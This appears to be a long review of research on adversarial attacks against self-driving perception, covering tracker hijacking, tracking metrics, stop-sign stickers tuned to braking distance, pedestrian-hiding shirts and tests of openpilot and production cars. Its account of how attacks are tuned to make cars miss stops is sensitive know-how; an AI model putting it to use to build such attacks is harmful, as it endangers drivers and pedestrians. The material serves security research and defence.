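With R = 60, the tracker keeps the false track for up to two seconds after the attack ends. A parked car that seems to pull out could trigger an emergency stop. The real vehicle has no track until the detector has found it in 6 consecutive frames. A large R therefore protects against erased detections but prolongs the effect of shifted ones.

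A per-frame success rate barely reflects this. Fooling three frames out of 120 gives a rate of 2.5%. The rate could even be zero, because a slightly shifted box may still overlap the true one enough to count as correct. A tracker therefore makes it harder to attack through missed detections, but not through every kind of detector error.

The near-100% result for hijacking is based on narrow evidence. It comes from only 20 clips, and even a perfect score on that many would be compatible with a true success rate of about 83%. The researchers chose the clips for their suitability. They also altered the recorded images directly instead of using a printed pattern that had to work from a moving car, so *ControlLoc* (2024) classes the attack as digital and proposes a physical version.

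### Scoring the tracks

Jia and colleagues recommended scoring attacks by tracking accuracy instead of detection accuracy. Three measures are now common, and all compare the tracker's boxes with hand-labelled or simulated true boxes over a whole video.

*MOTA* (multiple object tracking accuracy) counts errors:

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false boxes + identity switches) / true boxes

An *identity switch* occurs when the tracker gives an object a different identity number from the one it had at its previous correct detection.

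*IDF1* measures how consistently the tracker keeps those numbers. It pairs each real object with at most one track for the whole video:

IDF1 = 2 × IDTP / (2 × IDTP + IDFP + IDFN)

IDTP is the number of boxes that match within these pairs, IDFP is the number of tracker boxes left over, and IDFN is the number of true boxes left over.

*HOTA* (higher order tracking accuracy) combines a detection score with an association score:

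HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

DetA is the number of correct boxes divided by the total of correct, missed and false boxes. AssA measures how closely each correct box's track matches the full path of the real object, averaged over all correct boxes. In *HOTA*, Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020) calculate the score at 19 levels of required overlap, from 0.05 to 0.95, and average the results.

Two invented cases show the differences. In each, one real car is in view for 100 frames, and every box on the car is in exactly the right place.

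| Case | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tracker follows the car for 40 frames, loses it for 20, then follows it for 40 under a new number | 79% | 44% | 57% |
| The tracker follows the car throughout but adds eight false boxes in every frame | −700% | 20% | 33% |

MOTA falls below zero in the second case because the number of false boxes has no upper limit, while the number of true boxes in the denominator is fixed. IDF1 and HOTA cannot go below zero.

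The first tracker scores better on all three measures, although it loses the car for 20 frames. It is more dangerous than the second if the car brakes hard during those frames, but less dangerous if the false boxes lie in the driving lane.

MOTA also improves on per-frame scoring less than its name implies. Luiten and colleagues found that for the ten best trackers on a pedestrian benchmark, misses and false boxes affected the score about 100 times as much as identity switches. Across 175 trackers, a version of MOTA without identity switches explained more than 99% of the variation in the full score. MOTA therefore mostly counts per-frame errors, though in the tracker's output.

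HOTA gives tracking more weight, but it scores each detection partly on later frames. Luiten and colleagues consider this unsuitable for self-driving cars, which must act on the tracks they have at that moment. They propose a variant that uses only past frames. They also note that a driver-assistance system mainly needs to find every pedestrian and avoid false detections, while consistent identities may matter less.

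### A 2026 test in simulated traffic

Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) used these measures in *Adversarial Tracking* to test SORT and three related trackers in the driving simulator CARLA. They combined each tracker with the detectors YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 and ran the attack for 300 consecutive frames on each of seven maps. The attack was designed to flood the detector with small false boxes, not to hide vehicles.

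When the researchers updated the alteration for every frame, HOTA for the YOLOv3-based trackers fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. For the YOLOv4-based trackers, it fell to 25–27%. The lowest MOTA was −772.60%, or about 8.7 errors for every true box. At least 7.7 of these must have been false boxes, since each true box can contribute at most one miss or identity switch.

Wu and colleagues concluded that attacking the detector alone is enough to compromise the tracking system. Their attack differs from the one Jia and colleagues studied in 2019, which may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other. Jia and colleagues asked how long a detector must miss an object before the tracker drops it. Wu and colleagues added false boxes in frame after frame, which gives a tracker many chances to accept false objects. In the first frames, when false boxes were still rare, the trackers were largely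 unaffected.

Some of the false objects would also matter little on a road. In a second test, Wu and colleagues applied one fixed alteration to every frame, which was generally less effective. YOLOv3 mostly labelled the resulting false objects as birds, and YOLOv4 mostly labelled them as chairs. The researchers note that driving systems mainly track vehicles and often filter out boxes with labels like these.

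Both tests changed the digital image in every frame, which requires access to the data between the camera and the detector. A sticker or poster does not give an attacker that access. *See No Evil* (2025) treats digital attacks as an upper bound for this reason. In its tests on a tracker that follows objects matching a verbal description, a digital attack lowered HOTA from 68.70 to 49.89, while a physical attack that blurs the camera image with sound lowered it only to 56.87.

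Newer trackers may be vulnerable to shorter attacks. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) examines trackers that pass a learned description of each object from one frame to the next. Its attacks last one frame in digital tests and three in simulated physical ones. H and R alone may not be enough to predict how such a tracker responds, because an error can also enter the description.

Wu and colleagues scored the tracks but not how a car would respond to them. HOTA could fall from 55% to 16% because the tracker reported hundreds of nonexistent birds beside the road or because it lost the vehicle directly ahead. A car that has to brake needs the tracker to be following the right object when braking must begin, and none of the three scores measures that.

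## Stop signs and a simulated car that must brake in time

A hidden stop sign causes harm only if the car fails to stop, so a full test has to include the planning software and the brakes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022) presented early results from such a test in *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving*, a conference poster, and found that two well-known stop-sign attacks had no effect on how a simulated car drove. In the full study a year later, Wang and colleagues tested three attacks on four detectors and again found no missed stops. But when they redesigned two of the attacks around the car's braking distance, the car missed about 70% of its stops.

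### Filming the signs and replaying the results

For each detector, they chose the attack with the best published per-frame results. They used the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues (2018) against YOLOv2, those of Zhao and colleagues against YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and those of Jia and colleagues (2022) against YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. None of the three groups supplied its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt two of the attacks and printed the third from images that Zhao's group shared. The test then had six steps:

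1. They printed the altered signs at full size and placed them beside a real road.
2. They filmed each sign with a phone from the driving lane, from 45 metres away to 4 metres, where the stop line drops out of the camera's view. They divided this approach into eight distance bins of 5 metres and a last one of 1 metre.
3. They ran at least 400 frames from each bin through the detector and calculated the share in which it found the sign.
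4. In the driving simulator SVL, they took the sign's true position from the simulator and randomly dropped detections at the measured rate. If an attack had succeeded in 60% of frames in a bin, each detection there had a 60% chance of disappearing.
5. They passed the remaining detections to a tracker, a lane-following planner from the driving system Baidu Apollo, and standard controllers for speed and steering.
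6. They ran the car ten times at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour from random starting positions. A run counted as a violation if the car passed the stop line.

The detector processes only real footage, so the test doesn't depend on whether a simulated sticker fools it as well as a printed one. The loop is still closed, because braking changes the car's distance from the sign and therefore the rate at which detections drop out.

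### High per-frame rates and no missed stops

None of the attacks caused a violation. Their per-frame success rates ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%, but much of that success was not due to the attacks. The published rates are plain averages over the nine bins, and they count every missed frame. The detection rates for the clean sign show how many frames the detectors would have missed anyway:

| Attack | Detector | Missed with the attack | Missed with a clean sign | Difference |
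|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 5 points |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 44.5% | 9 points |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 9 points |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 15 points |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 5 points |

YOLOv2 never detected the clean sign beyond 20 metres, and five of the nine distance bins lie beyond that, so even a blank sticker would have scored at least 56% against it.

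The YOLOv2 result also covers fewer speeds than it seems to. Wang and colleagues report no violations at any of the three speeds, with or without the attack, but their later comparison includes only cases in which the car always stopped for a clean sign. It leaves out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 miles per hour and YOLOv3 at 35. The 71.2% success rate with no missed stops therefore comes from ten runs at 25 miles per hour. Ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 31%.

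The rebuilt attacks may also have been weaker than the originals. The rebuilt version of Eykholt and colleagues' attack came close, succeeding in 61.0% of frames within 30 feet, compared with 63.5% in the original paper. But Jia and colleagues had reported success in 96.48% of frames in their own road test, whereas the rebuilt version of their attack almost never hid the sign from YOLOv5 between 5 and 20 metres. Filming a roadside sign from the lane, rather than driving straight at it, may explain some of the difference. If the original attack works in 96% of frames throughout the approach, this simulated car would probably have run the stop sign.

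### The distance a car needs to stop

A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a needs v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers:

braking distance = v² / (2a)

With hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, the braking distance is about 10 metres at 25 miles per hour, 15 metres at 30 and 20 metres at 35. If the system is tracking the sign when the car is this far from the line, the car can still stop in time. If it only detects the sign later, the car will stop past the line.

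This explains why the attack of Zhao and colleagues failed against YOLOv3 at 30 miles per hour. The detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, just before the car had to brake. At 20 frames a second, the car captures seven or eight frames in that stretch. If the tracker needs four detections in a row and the detector misses frames independently, the tracker will have registered the sign by the braking point in about nine approaches out of ten. The attack hid the sign in every frame beyond 25 metres, but this made little difference because the car did not need to brake there.

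Wang and colleagues define a *system-critical range* of distances, which starts where a detection can first affect the outcome and ends at the braking distance. The tracker's memory could make the range start much farther away. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 27 metres in two seconds, so a tracker with a two-second memory could still hold a sign at 15 metres that was last detected at 42. None of the YOLO detectors found even a clean sign that far away, so the researchers start the range where the detector first finds a clean sign in a small share of frames. If the tracker drops a sign after five missed frames, a detection lasts for only 3 or 4 metres at this speed, and detections in most of the range matter much less.

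*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* applies a similar idea to a stopped car ahead, counting a missed detection as hazardous only inside a marked region of interest.

The average success rate within the system-critical range is a surrogate measure that researchers can calculate without a simulator, using only the per-frame results and the braking distance. For the untuned attacks on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, Wang and colleagues give averages of 33.1%, 33.8% and 26.6%. These figures match averages that start at 5 metres, although a car needs at least 10 metres to stop at any of the tested speeds. If the range starts at the braking distance instead, the attack on YOLOv5 averages 53% at 35 miles per hour, and the one on YOLOv3 averages 56% at 30. Neither attack caused any violations, so even an average over the right distances can be misleading.

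### Why a driving camera mostly sees small signs

The study attributes the weakness of the older attacks partly to the sign sizes their designers used. To make a pattern work from different distances, an attacker adjusts it on images of the sign at many sizes. The older attacks gave every size in pixels the same weight, but a camera in a moving car doesn't record all sizes equally often.

In a simple camera model, an object of real size L at distance D has the image size:

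s = L × f / D

Here f is the camera's focal length. Suppose the car starts at distance D₀, drives at a constant speed v and takes η frames a second. After F frames, it is at distance D = D₀ − vF/η. Replacing D with Lf/s and solving for F gives:

F = (η/v) × (D₀ − Lf/s)

F is the number of frames the camera has taken by the time the sign reaches size s. Its derivative is the number of frames for each small increase in size:

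dF/ds = ηLf / (v × s²)

On a given approach, everything on the right except s is constant, so the frequency of each size is proportional to 1/s². A size twice as large occurs a quarter as often. The following example uses a sign that is 30 pixels high at 40 metres, a speed of 25 miles per hour and 20 frames a second:

| Stretch of road | Growth of the sign | Frames | Frames per pixel of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
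| 40 to 20 m | 30 to 60 pixels | 36 | 1.2 |
| 20 to 10 m | 60 to 120 pixels | 18 | 0.3 |
| 10 to 5 m | 120 to 240 pixels | 9 | 0.075 |

If a designer weights all these sizes equally, 57% of the images come from the last 5 metres of the example. The car takes only 14% of its frames there, and by then it's too late to stop.

Wang and colleagues checked the formula with 30 simulated drives at 25 miles per hour and found a similar distribution. The formula holds only while the speed is constant. Once the car brakes, it captures more frames per metre, but by then it has already responded to the sign.

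They also compared two versions of Eykholt's attack entirely in simulation. The version designed for signs of 30 to 416 pixels worked best when the car was too close to respond. It hid the sign in 98.6% of frames at 4 to 5 metres but in only 1.0% at 15 to 20 metres. The version designed for signs of 30 to 100 pixels hid it in 6.7% of frames at 4 to 5 metres and 81.1% at 15 to 20 metres.

### Attacks tuned to the system-critical range

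Wang and colleagues then developed SysAdv, which redesigns the attacks to use realistic size frequencies and only distances in the system-critical range. They printed and filmed the new signs and repeated the simulation for six combinations of detector and speed in which the car always stopped for a clean sign.

Correcting both the size frequencies and the range raised the violation rate from zero to an average of about 70%. Correcting only the size frequencies raised it to 20%, and correcting only the range raised it to 28%.

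The per-frame success rates rose much less, from 71.2% to 87.8% for YOLOv2, from 53.3% to 70.4% for YOLOv3 and from 41.0% to 62.3% for YOLOv5. The untuned attack on YOLOv2 and the tuned attack on YOLOv3 have almost the same rate, about 71% and 70%. Yet the car stopped every time under the YOLOv2 attack and ran every stop sign at 30 miles per hour under the YOLOv3 attack.

The violation rates follow the attack's success in its weakest bin within the system-critical range:

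| Detector and speed | Untuned: weakest bin | Untuned: violations | Tuned: weakest bin | Tuned: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, 25 mph | 23.8% | 0% | 88.0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 34.7% | 40% |
| YOLOv3, 30 mph | 12.7% | 0% | 94.0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 4.3% | 0% |
| YOLOv5, 30 mph | 0.3% | 0% | 47.2% | 80% |
| YOLOv5, 35 mph | 11.8% | 0% | 93.4% | 100% |

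A hiding attack can fail if it works poorly over just one stretch of the approach, because that can be enough for the tracker to pick up the sign. A further change, meant to improve the attack on YOLOv5 at 25 miles per hour, raised its success rate from 4.3% to 42.1% between 10 and 15 metres but reduced it from 93.4% to 23.8% between 20 and 25 metres. The tracker could then pick up the sign from farther away, and the car ran only one stop sign in ten.

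The older attacks caused no violations, but that does not guarantee safety. They failed because they were weak over a few critical metres, and an attacker who knows the braking distance can concentrate on those metres. The tuned attacks still had trouble close to the sign, where most of the attacks worked worst. This protected slower cars, because a car at 25 miles per hour can wait until it is 10 metres away before it brakes.

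### Tracker settings and weaker braking

Wang and colleagues repeated the test on YOLOv5 at 35 miles per hour with three pairs of tracker thresholds. Two pairs came from the driving systems Apollo and Autoware.AI, and the third came from a research tracker with a long memory. They also reduced the braking deceleration from 6 to 3.4 metres per second squared.

| H and R, in frames | Untuned, hard braking | Untuned, gentle braking | Tuned, hard braking | Tuned, gentle braking |
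|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 (Apollo) | 0% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 and 5 (Autoware.AI) | 0% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 4 and 40 (research tracker) | 0% | 40% | 100% | 100% |

With hard braking, the length of the tracker's memory, R, made no difference. The tuned attack succeeded in about 98% of frames before the braking point, so the tracker almost never received the four detections in a row that would have made R matter.

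Braking strength mattered more. With gentle braking, the same untuned stickers that had caused no violations caused them in 20% to 50% of runs. A car whose manufacturer limits braking for comfort is therefore easier to attack, because it has to detect the sign earlier to stop in time.

The study gives no results for a clean sign with gentle braking, so it is unclear how many of these violations the attack caused. At 3.4 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 36 metres. YOLOv5 found even the clean sign in only 25.3% of frames between 35 and 40 metres, so the car might often have stopped too late without any attack. The formula predicts a violation in nearly every run with the untuned attack, because the detector never found that sign beyond 35 metres, but the simulated car evidently had more room to stop than the formula allows.

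### Pedestrians

The older attacks did often cause collisions when the target was a person. Wang and colleagues tested a published T-shirt pattern that makes detectors miss the wearer. The car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with the original pattern and about 82% with a tuned version.

| Detector | Speed | Collisions, original pattern | Collisions, tuned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 20% | 50% |
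| YOLOv2 | 30 and 35 mph | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 50% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 50% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 35 mph | 80% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 70% |
| YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 10% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 60% | 90% |

The original pattern's average per-frame success rates were 67%, 54% and 53% for the three detectors. The untuned stop signs averaged 71%, 53% and 41%. The same average can therefore occur with no missed stops at signs and with frequent collisions with pedestrians.

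The bin with the lowest success rate again explains much of the difference. Against YOLOv3 at 35 miles per hour, the T-shirt's lowest success rate before the braking point was 75.7%, and the car hit the pedestrian in 80% of runs. At 25 miles per hour, the lowest rate was 3.8%, and there were no collisions.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for stop signs. The researchers added the patterns to recorded video digitally rather than printing them. They also give no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so the pattern may not have caused some of the collisions.

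### What the replay leaves out

The simulation treats each frame in a bin as a separate random draw. On a real road, a detector's misses cluster, and the effect of that clustering depends on whether the tracker is already following the object.

When the tracker has not yet accepted a sign, the car can benefit if detections are clustered together rather than scattered at random. Against the tuned attack at 30 miles per hour, YOLOv5 found the sign in 52.8% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. If these detections are independent, four in a row occur in only about 20% of approaches, which fits the 80% violation rate in the simulator. But if the detector finds the sign in every frame on 52.8% of approaches and in none on the others, the violation rate falls to about 47% with the same per-frame result. Dropping detections at random may therefore exaggerate the danger of moderately strong attacks.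 It matters much less in bins where the detector finds the sign almost always or almost never, and most of the bins behind the original result are of this kind.

Clustered misses are more dangerous when the tracker already holds the object. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) used an earlier version of the same simulator with Apollo and had the car follow another vehicle. They varied the share of frames with a detection and the length of the gaps between detections, and found that gap length affected collisions much more. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

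A better replay would therefore preserve the order of detections as well as their frequency. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) did this in *PEM* by measuring how often an object passes from detected to missed and back, separately for each zone around the car, so that the chance of a detection depends on whether the previous frame had one. They note that a model built from real recordings still needs physical tests to validate it properly. The right model can also depend on what causes the errors. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception system is safe, allows the relationship between single-frame errors and sequences of errors to differ between road conditions.

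The replay also places the box for every surviving detection at the sign's true position in the simulator. It therefore can't show the effect of an attack that shifts a box to one side, as the tracker hijacking in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) did.

All the violation rates come from one simulator, with the car driving on one map in sunny midday conditions, and the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on real vehicles remains unclear. Their poster had announced tests on a vehicle-sized research chassis, but the full study leaves real vehicles to future work. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) printed a SysAdv patch for a different detector and camera and found it ineffective between 20 and 12 metres, the range in which a car travelling at 30 miles per hour has to start braking.

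## Attacks on complete driving software in simulators and small cars

In the stop-sign replay, the simulated car received randomly generated detections at rates measured on film. Most closed-loop studies from 2025 and 2026 instead run the whole driving program, which processes simulated camera images and controls the car. They score an attack by what the car does, such as leaving its lane or stopping in the wrong place.

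### Steering rules that overrule a fooled model

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three driving programs, or *agents*, from a public competition in the simulator CARLA, without changing the agents' code. The attacker knew the neural network in each agent but not the rest of the software, and could place patterns in the scene.

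The network in the agent Rails directly outputs steering, throttle and brake commands. The agents NEAT and TCP use *waypoints*, a list of positions the car should pass through next. A *PID controller*, a standard formula that corrects a course using its past and present errors, turns the waypoints into commands. Both agents also have a GPS rule that steers the car towards the next point on the route if the waypoints point too far away from it.

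A pattern designed to stop the car worked against all three agents. With TCP, it worked in all three trials, while a patch of random noise had no effect. The GPS rule corrects only the car's direction, so it doesn't counteract a false command to stop.

Wong and colleagues also tried to steer TCP and NEAT out of their lane, and every attempt failed. The patterns did change the direction of the waypoints, so the researchers switched off the GPS rule to see what had protected the car. They also replaced the model's direction with a constant false one.

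| Agent | False direction comes from | GPS rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Pattern | On | Stays in lane |
| TCP | Pattern | Off | Leaves lane |
| NEAT | Pattern | On | Stays in lane |
| NEAT | Pattern | Off | Stays in lane |
| Both | Constant false value | On | Stays in lane |
| Both | Constant false value | Off | Leaves lane |

The attack on TCP failed because of the GPS rule. NEAT had a second protection, probably its PID controller, which let a constant false direction through but blocked the weaker change the pattern caused.

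Wong and colleagues calculated that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. But they ran attacks at only two locations and reported no model-level success rate, so the study shows what can block a model's wrong output but doesn't measure how often that happens. They also switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patterns, which made the attacks easier than they would be with printed patterns.

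### More false stop signs, but no stop

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, measured an appearing attack at both levels. They dressed simulated pedestrians in shirts with a picture of a red flower, altered to make a detector report a stop sign. When there were two pedestrians, each shirt carried half the picture. An attack counted as a success only if the car stopped completely while the agent was reporting a stop sign.

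| Pedestrians | Shirts | Stop-sign reports per run | Full stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, standing | Plain | 10.1 | 0 of 10 |
| One, standing | Altered flower | 18.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Two, standing | Plain | 21.8 | 0 of 10 |
| Two, standing | Altered flower | 25.8 | 0 of 10 |
| Two, walking | Plain | 13.0 | 1 of 10 |
| Two, walking | Ordinary flower | 23.0 | 3 of 10 |
| Two, walking | Altered flower | 22.3 | 5 of 10 |

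The standing pair with the altered flower caused more false reports than the walking pair but never stopped the car. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that the walking pair kept pace with the car and stayed in view, so the repeated reports slowed the car before the intersection and made a full stop more likely. Because the runs varied in length, the number of reports is not a per-frame rate.

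The evidence that the alteration itself mattered is weak. With ten runs each, the difference between five stops and three could easily be due to chance. Even the difference between five stops and the single stop with plain shirts has a p-value of about 0.14 in Fisher's exact test.

### Emergency brakes and drivers

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested openpilot, a program that steers a car and keeps its distance from the one ahead. They changed the model's output directly, by amounts that earlier attacks had achieved, rather than showing patterns to the camera. The model-level success rate is therefore 100% by design, and the study measures only what happens once the output is wrong.

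One type of error changed the estimated distance to the car ahead by 10 to 38 metres. Another changed the curvature of the planned path by 3%, and a third combined the two. For each type, the researchers ran 120 drives at 50 miles per hour across six traffic situations. A simulated driver braked or steered 2.5 seconds after a warning or visible danger, after the car had travelled 56 metres. The table shows the share of drives that ended in a collision or lane departure.

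| Protection | Wrong distance | Wrong curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Driver | 60% | 52% | 31% |
| Driver and limits on commands | 55% | 54% | 62% |
| Emergency braking using the false data | 81% | 60% | 74% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 0% | 59% | 58% |
| Driver, limits and braking with its own sensor | 0% | 47% | 48% |
| Machine-learning backup controller | 68% | 60% | 77% |

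The 60% figure for the driver alone is based on the study's stated prevention rate, although the study's separate counts of collisions and lane departures add up to only 52%.

Automatic emergency braking with its own sensor prevented every accident caused by a wrong distance. When it used the same false data as openpilot, it prevented 19% of them. An emergency brake therefore can't be assumed to stop an attack unless its data are independent of the attacked camera.

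Emergency braking also prevented about 40% of the accidents caused by wrong curvature, although it isn't designed to keep a car in its lane. The car often accelerated towards the vehicle ahead, which triggered the brake before the car left its lane. Every test included a vehicle ahead, so this protection might disappear on an empty road.

With both errors, the accident rate was lowest with the driver alone, at 31%. Adding command limits and emergency braking raised it to 48%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the brake overriding the driver. That can't be the whole explanation, because adding only the limits raised it to 62%.

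The driver's reaction time mattered most for steering errors. A driver who reacted in one second prevented 77.5% of the accidents caused by wrong curvature, compared with 40% for one who took 3.5 seconds.

### How far from the line the car stops

In *AdROD*, Wu and colleagues tested a defence against hiding attacks and distinguished cars that stopped just past the line from those that never braked, which is more dangerous. The defence runs up to ten randomly varied versions of the detector, because a pattern is unlikely to fool them all. AdROD-I runs them on every frame, while AdROD-II starts them only after a tracked object has suddenly disappeared for three frames.

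The simulated car begins to stop once it has detected a stop sign in three frames within a short time, at least two of them consecutive. In a *safe stop*, the car halts before the stop line. In a *marginal stop*, it halts on the line or slightly beyond it. In a *missed stop*, it never confirms the sign and doesn't brake. For safe and marginal stops, Wu and colleagues also measured the car's distance to the line, with negative values for stops beyond it.

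Without an attack, the car always stopped safely at 20 to 40 km/h. With a SysAdv patch on the sign, the undefended car did worse at higher speeds. At 40 km/h, it missed more than half its stops even when the researchers weakened the patch by partly matching its brightness to the surroundings. The car missed no stops at any speed when defended by AdROD-I. With AdROD-II, it missed stops only at 40 km/h, and rarely.

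The per-frame results rank the two versions differently from the stopping distances. In an outdoor test with a printed patch, the attack succeeded in 2.5% of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II. But in the simulator, AdROD-II stopped the car slightly farther from the line at 20 to 35 km/h, because its tracker followed the sign continuously once the defence had started. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I did better, because the car travelled farther while AdROD-II waited for three missed frames.

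The outdoor results don't predict the simulated ones for the undefended car either. At 40 km/h and 20 frames a second, the car would take about 14 frames between 20 and 12 metres, where the printed patch did not work, easily enough to confirm the sign. The simulated patch probably worked from farther away.

#### Running perception less often

A slow defence can itself make a car react late. On a small computer of the kind used in vehicles, AdROD-I processed only 5.4 frames a second. AdROD-II averaged 13.9 with the defence active and 68.7 without an attack. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with detection running less often, while the controls still updated 20 times a second using the latest detection result.

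At 40 km/h, a car travels 1.7 metres during three missed frames if the detector runs 20 times a second, and 6.7 metres if it runs five times a second. AdROD-II accordingly had more missed and marginal stops at 40 km/h when detection ran 5 to 10 times a second, though AdROD-I still missed none. Speed affected the undefended car much more than the detection rate did, as expected if the patch fools the detector however often it runs.

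The average stopping distance leaves out missed stops. If a car stops one metre before the line in five runs and drives past it without stopping in five others, the average is still one metre. The average is only useful alongside the share of missed stops.

### Small cars and limited computing power

A real car keeps moving while its software processes a frame, whereas a simulator can be paused until processing finishes. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, measured the effect of this processing time on a small robot car that followed a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. Its neural network picked a target point on the road in each image, and a simple controller steered towards it. They ran each attack ten times, with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack in each run.

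| Attack | Average steering deviation | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | None |
| False lane lines projected onto the road | 0.27 | 4% higher |
| Image altered in one step | 0.27 | 21% lower |
| Image altered in ten steps | 0.42 | 69% lower |
| Frames deliberately dropped | 0.08 | 75% lower |

The deviation is measured in the units of the steering command. Projected lines and the one-step alteration changed the steering by the same amount, but only the alteration slowed the computer. With ten steps, the computer took about 35 times as long as normal to process a frame.

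This slowdown occurred because the car's own computer calculated the alterations during the drive. This setup assumes that the attacker has already broken into the software. A printed pattern wouldn't slow the computer, but the result is still relevant to defences that need extra computing time. A 69% drop from the camera's nominal 30 frames a second leaves about nine, so a car at 40 km/h would travel 1.2 metres between frames instead of 0.4.

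Nguyen and colleagues' steering figures show that a false output reached the controls, but the study did not measure whether the car left its lane or hit anything. *Beyond Crash* (2026) measures a more direct outcome, whether an attacker can lead a car to a chosen destination. In its physical test, a vehicle driving ahead of a small car displays patterns on a phone, so the attack stays in view like the walking pedestrians in CARLA.

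### The costs of scoring by outcome

Vehicle outcomes reflect every later stage of the software and show when small errors build up. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted the text instructions given to two NVIDIA driving models. For the older model, the attack on the planned path succeeded in 34% of fixed recordings, even with repeated attempts. In closed-loop simulation, with one random corruption per step, it succeeded in 72% of drives. The two tests define success differently, but in the simulation each small deviation also changes the car's position at its next decision.

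Like per-frame rates, such scores need a baseline measured without an attack. Without any attack, 12 of 120 drives in the openpilot study ended in an accident, ten of them when the vehicle ahead braked suddenly to a stop. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found that only one of the 27 agents they examined stopped properly at stop signs, so a missed stop by any of the other 26 would be little evidence that an attack had worked.

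Teymoorianfard and colleagues correct for ordinary driving errors by subtracting them at each moment:

excess deviation = distance from the reference position under attack − distance from it on a clean drive

They count an attack as successful if the average excess is above a threshold over any continuous stretch of at least a set length. An average over the whole drive could hide a late failure, and a high value at a single moment could be noise. But two clean drives also differ, and a long drive has many stretches in which the excess might cross the threshold by chance. Comparing pairs of clean drives would show how often this happens.

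Outcomes also depend on the test conditions. Chen and colleagues tested openpilot with a driver, command limits and emergency braking that used the false data. It avoided 47% of accidents from wrong curvature on a dry road, but only 18% when they reduced the road's grip by 75%, even though the error in the model's output was the same. The simulator can matter too, so *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) accepts a failure as genuine only if it occurs in all three simulators tested. For real roads, *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting how often a human driver takes over, but a cautious driver would make the same system look worse.

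Combining several outcomes into one score can hide which kind of harm occurred. The CARLA competition's *driving score*, which *AD²* (2026) uses to evaluate attacks, is:

driving score = percentage of the route completed × penalty factor for violations

Running one stop sign multiplies the score by 0.8. An attack that makes the car run one stop sign but lets it finish its route results in a score of 80, while an attack that stops the car halfway, with no violation, results in a score of 50. By this measure, the second attack did more damage, although running the stop sign could be far more dangerous.

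A good outcome can also hide a serious perception failure. TCP stayed in its lane only because the GPS rule replaced the model's false direction, and removing that rule later would leave the car vulnerable to the same pattern. *MoDitector* (2025) addresses this problem by searching for accidents caused by one chosen part of the software. Wong and colleagues take a simpler approach, recording the output of each stage, then switching off the suspected protection and repeating the drive.

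## Hiding signs from four production cars

Production cars run closed software, so outsiders can find out whether an altered sign fools a car only by driving it past one. Wang and colleagues, who also ran the simulated stop-sign tests, did this in 2024 with four recent car models. They tested 30 combinations of attack, car and sign. The attack failed every time in 28 of them and succeeded every time in the other two. While looking for the reason, they found that three of the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass it.

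### Cars, signs and attacks

The researchers borrowed or rented the cars and called them C1 to C4. To keep the manufacturers anonymous, they published a list of five models, of which they had tested four: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

The researchers used a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, which is usually found in residential or school districts in the United States. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both, so there were five sign-recognition functions to attack across the four cars.

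Nobody outside the manufacturers knows which detection models the cars use, so all of these were transfer attacks. Wang and colleagues chose the three published hiding attacks whose printed patterns had already worked against models they were not made for. These attacks, by Eykholt and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues, were the same three used in the simulated tests.

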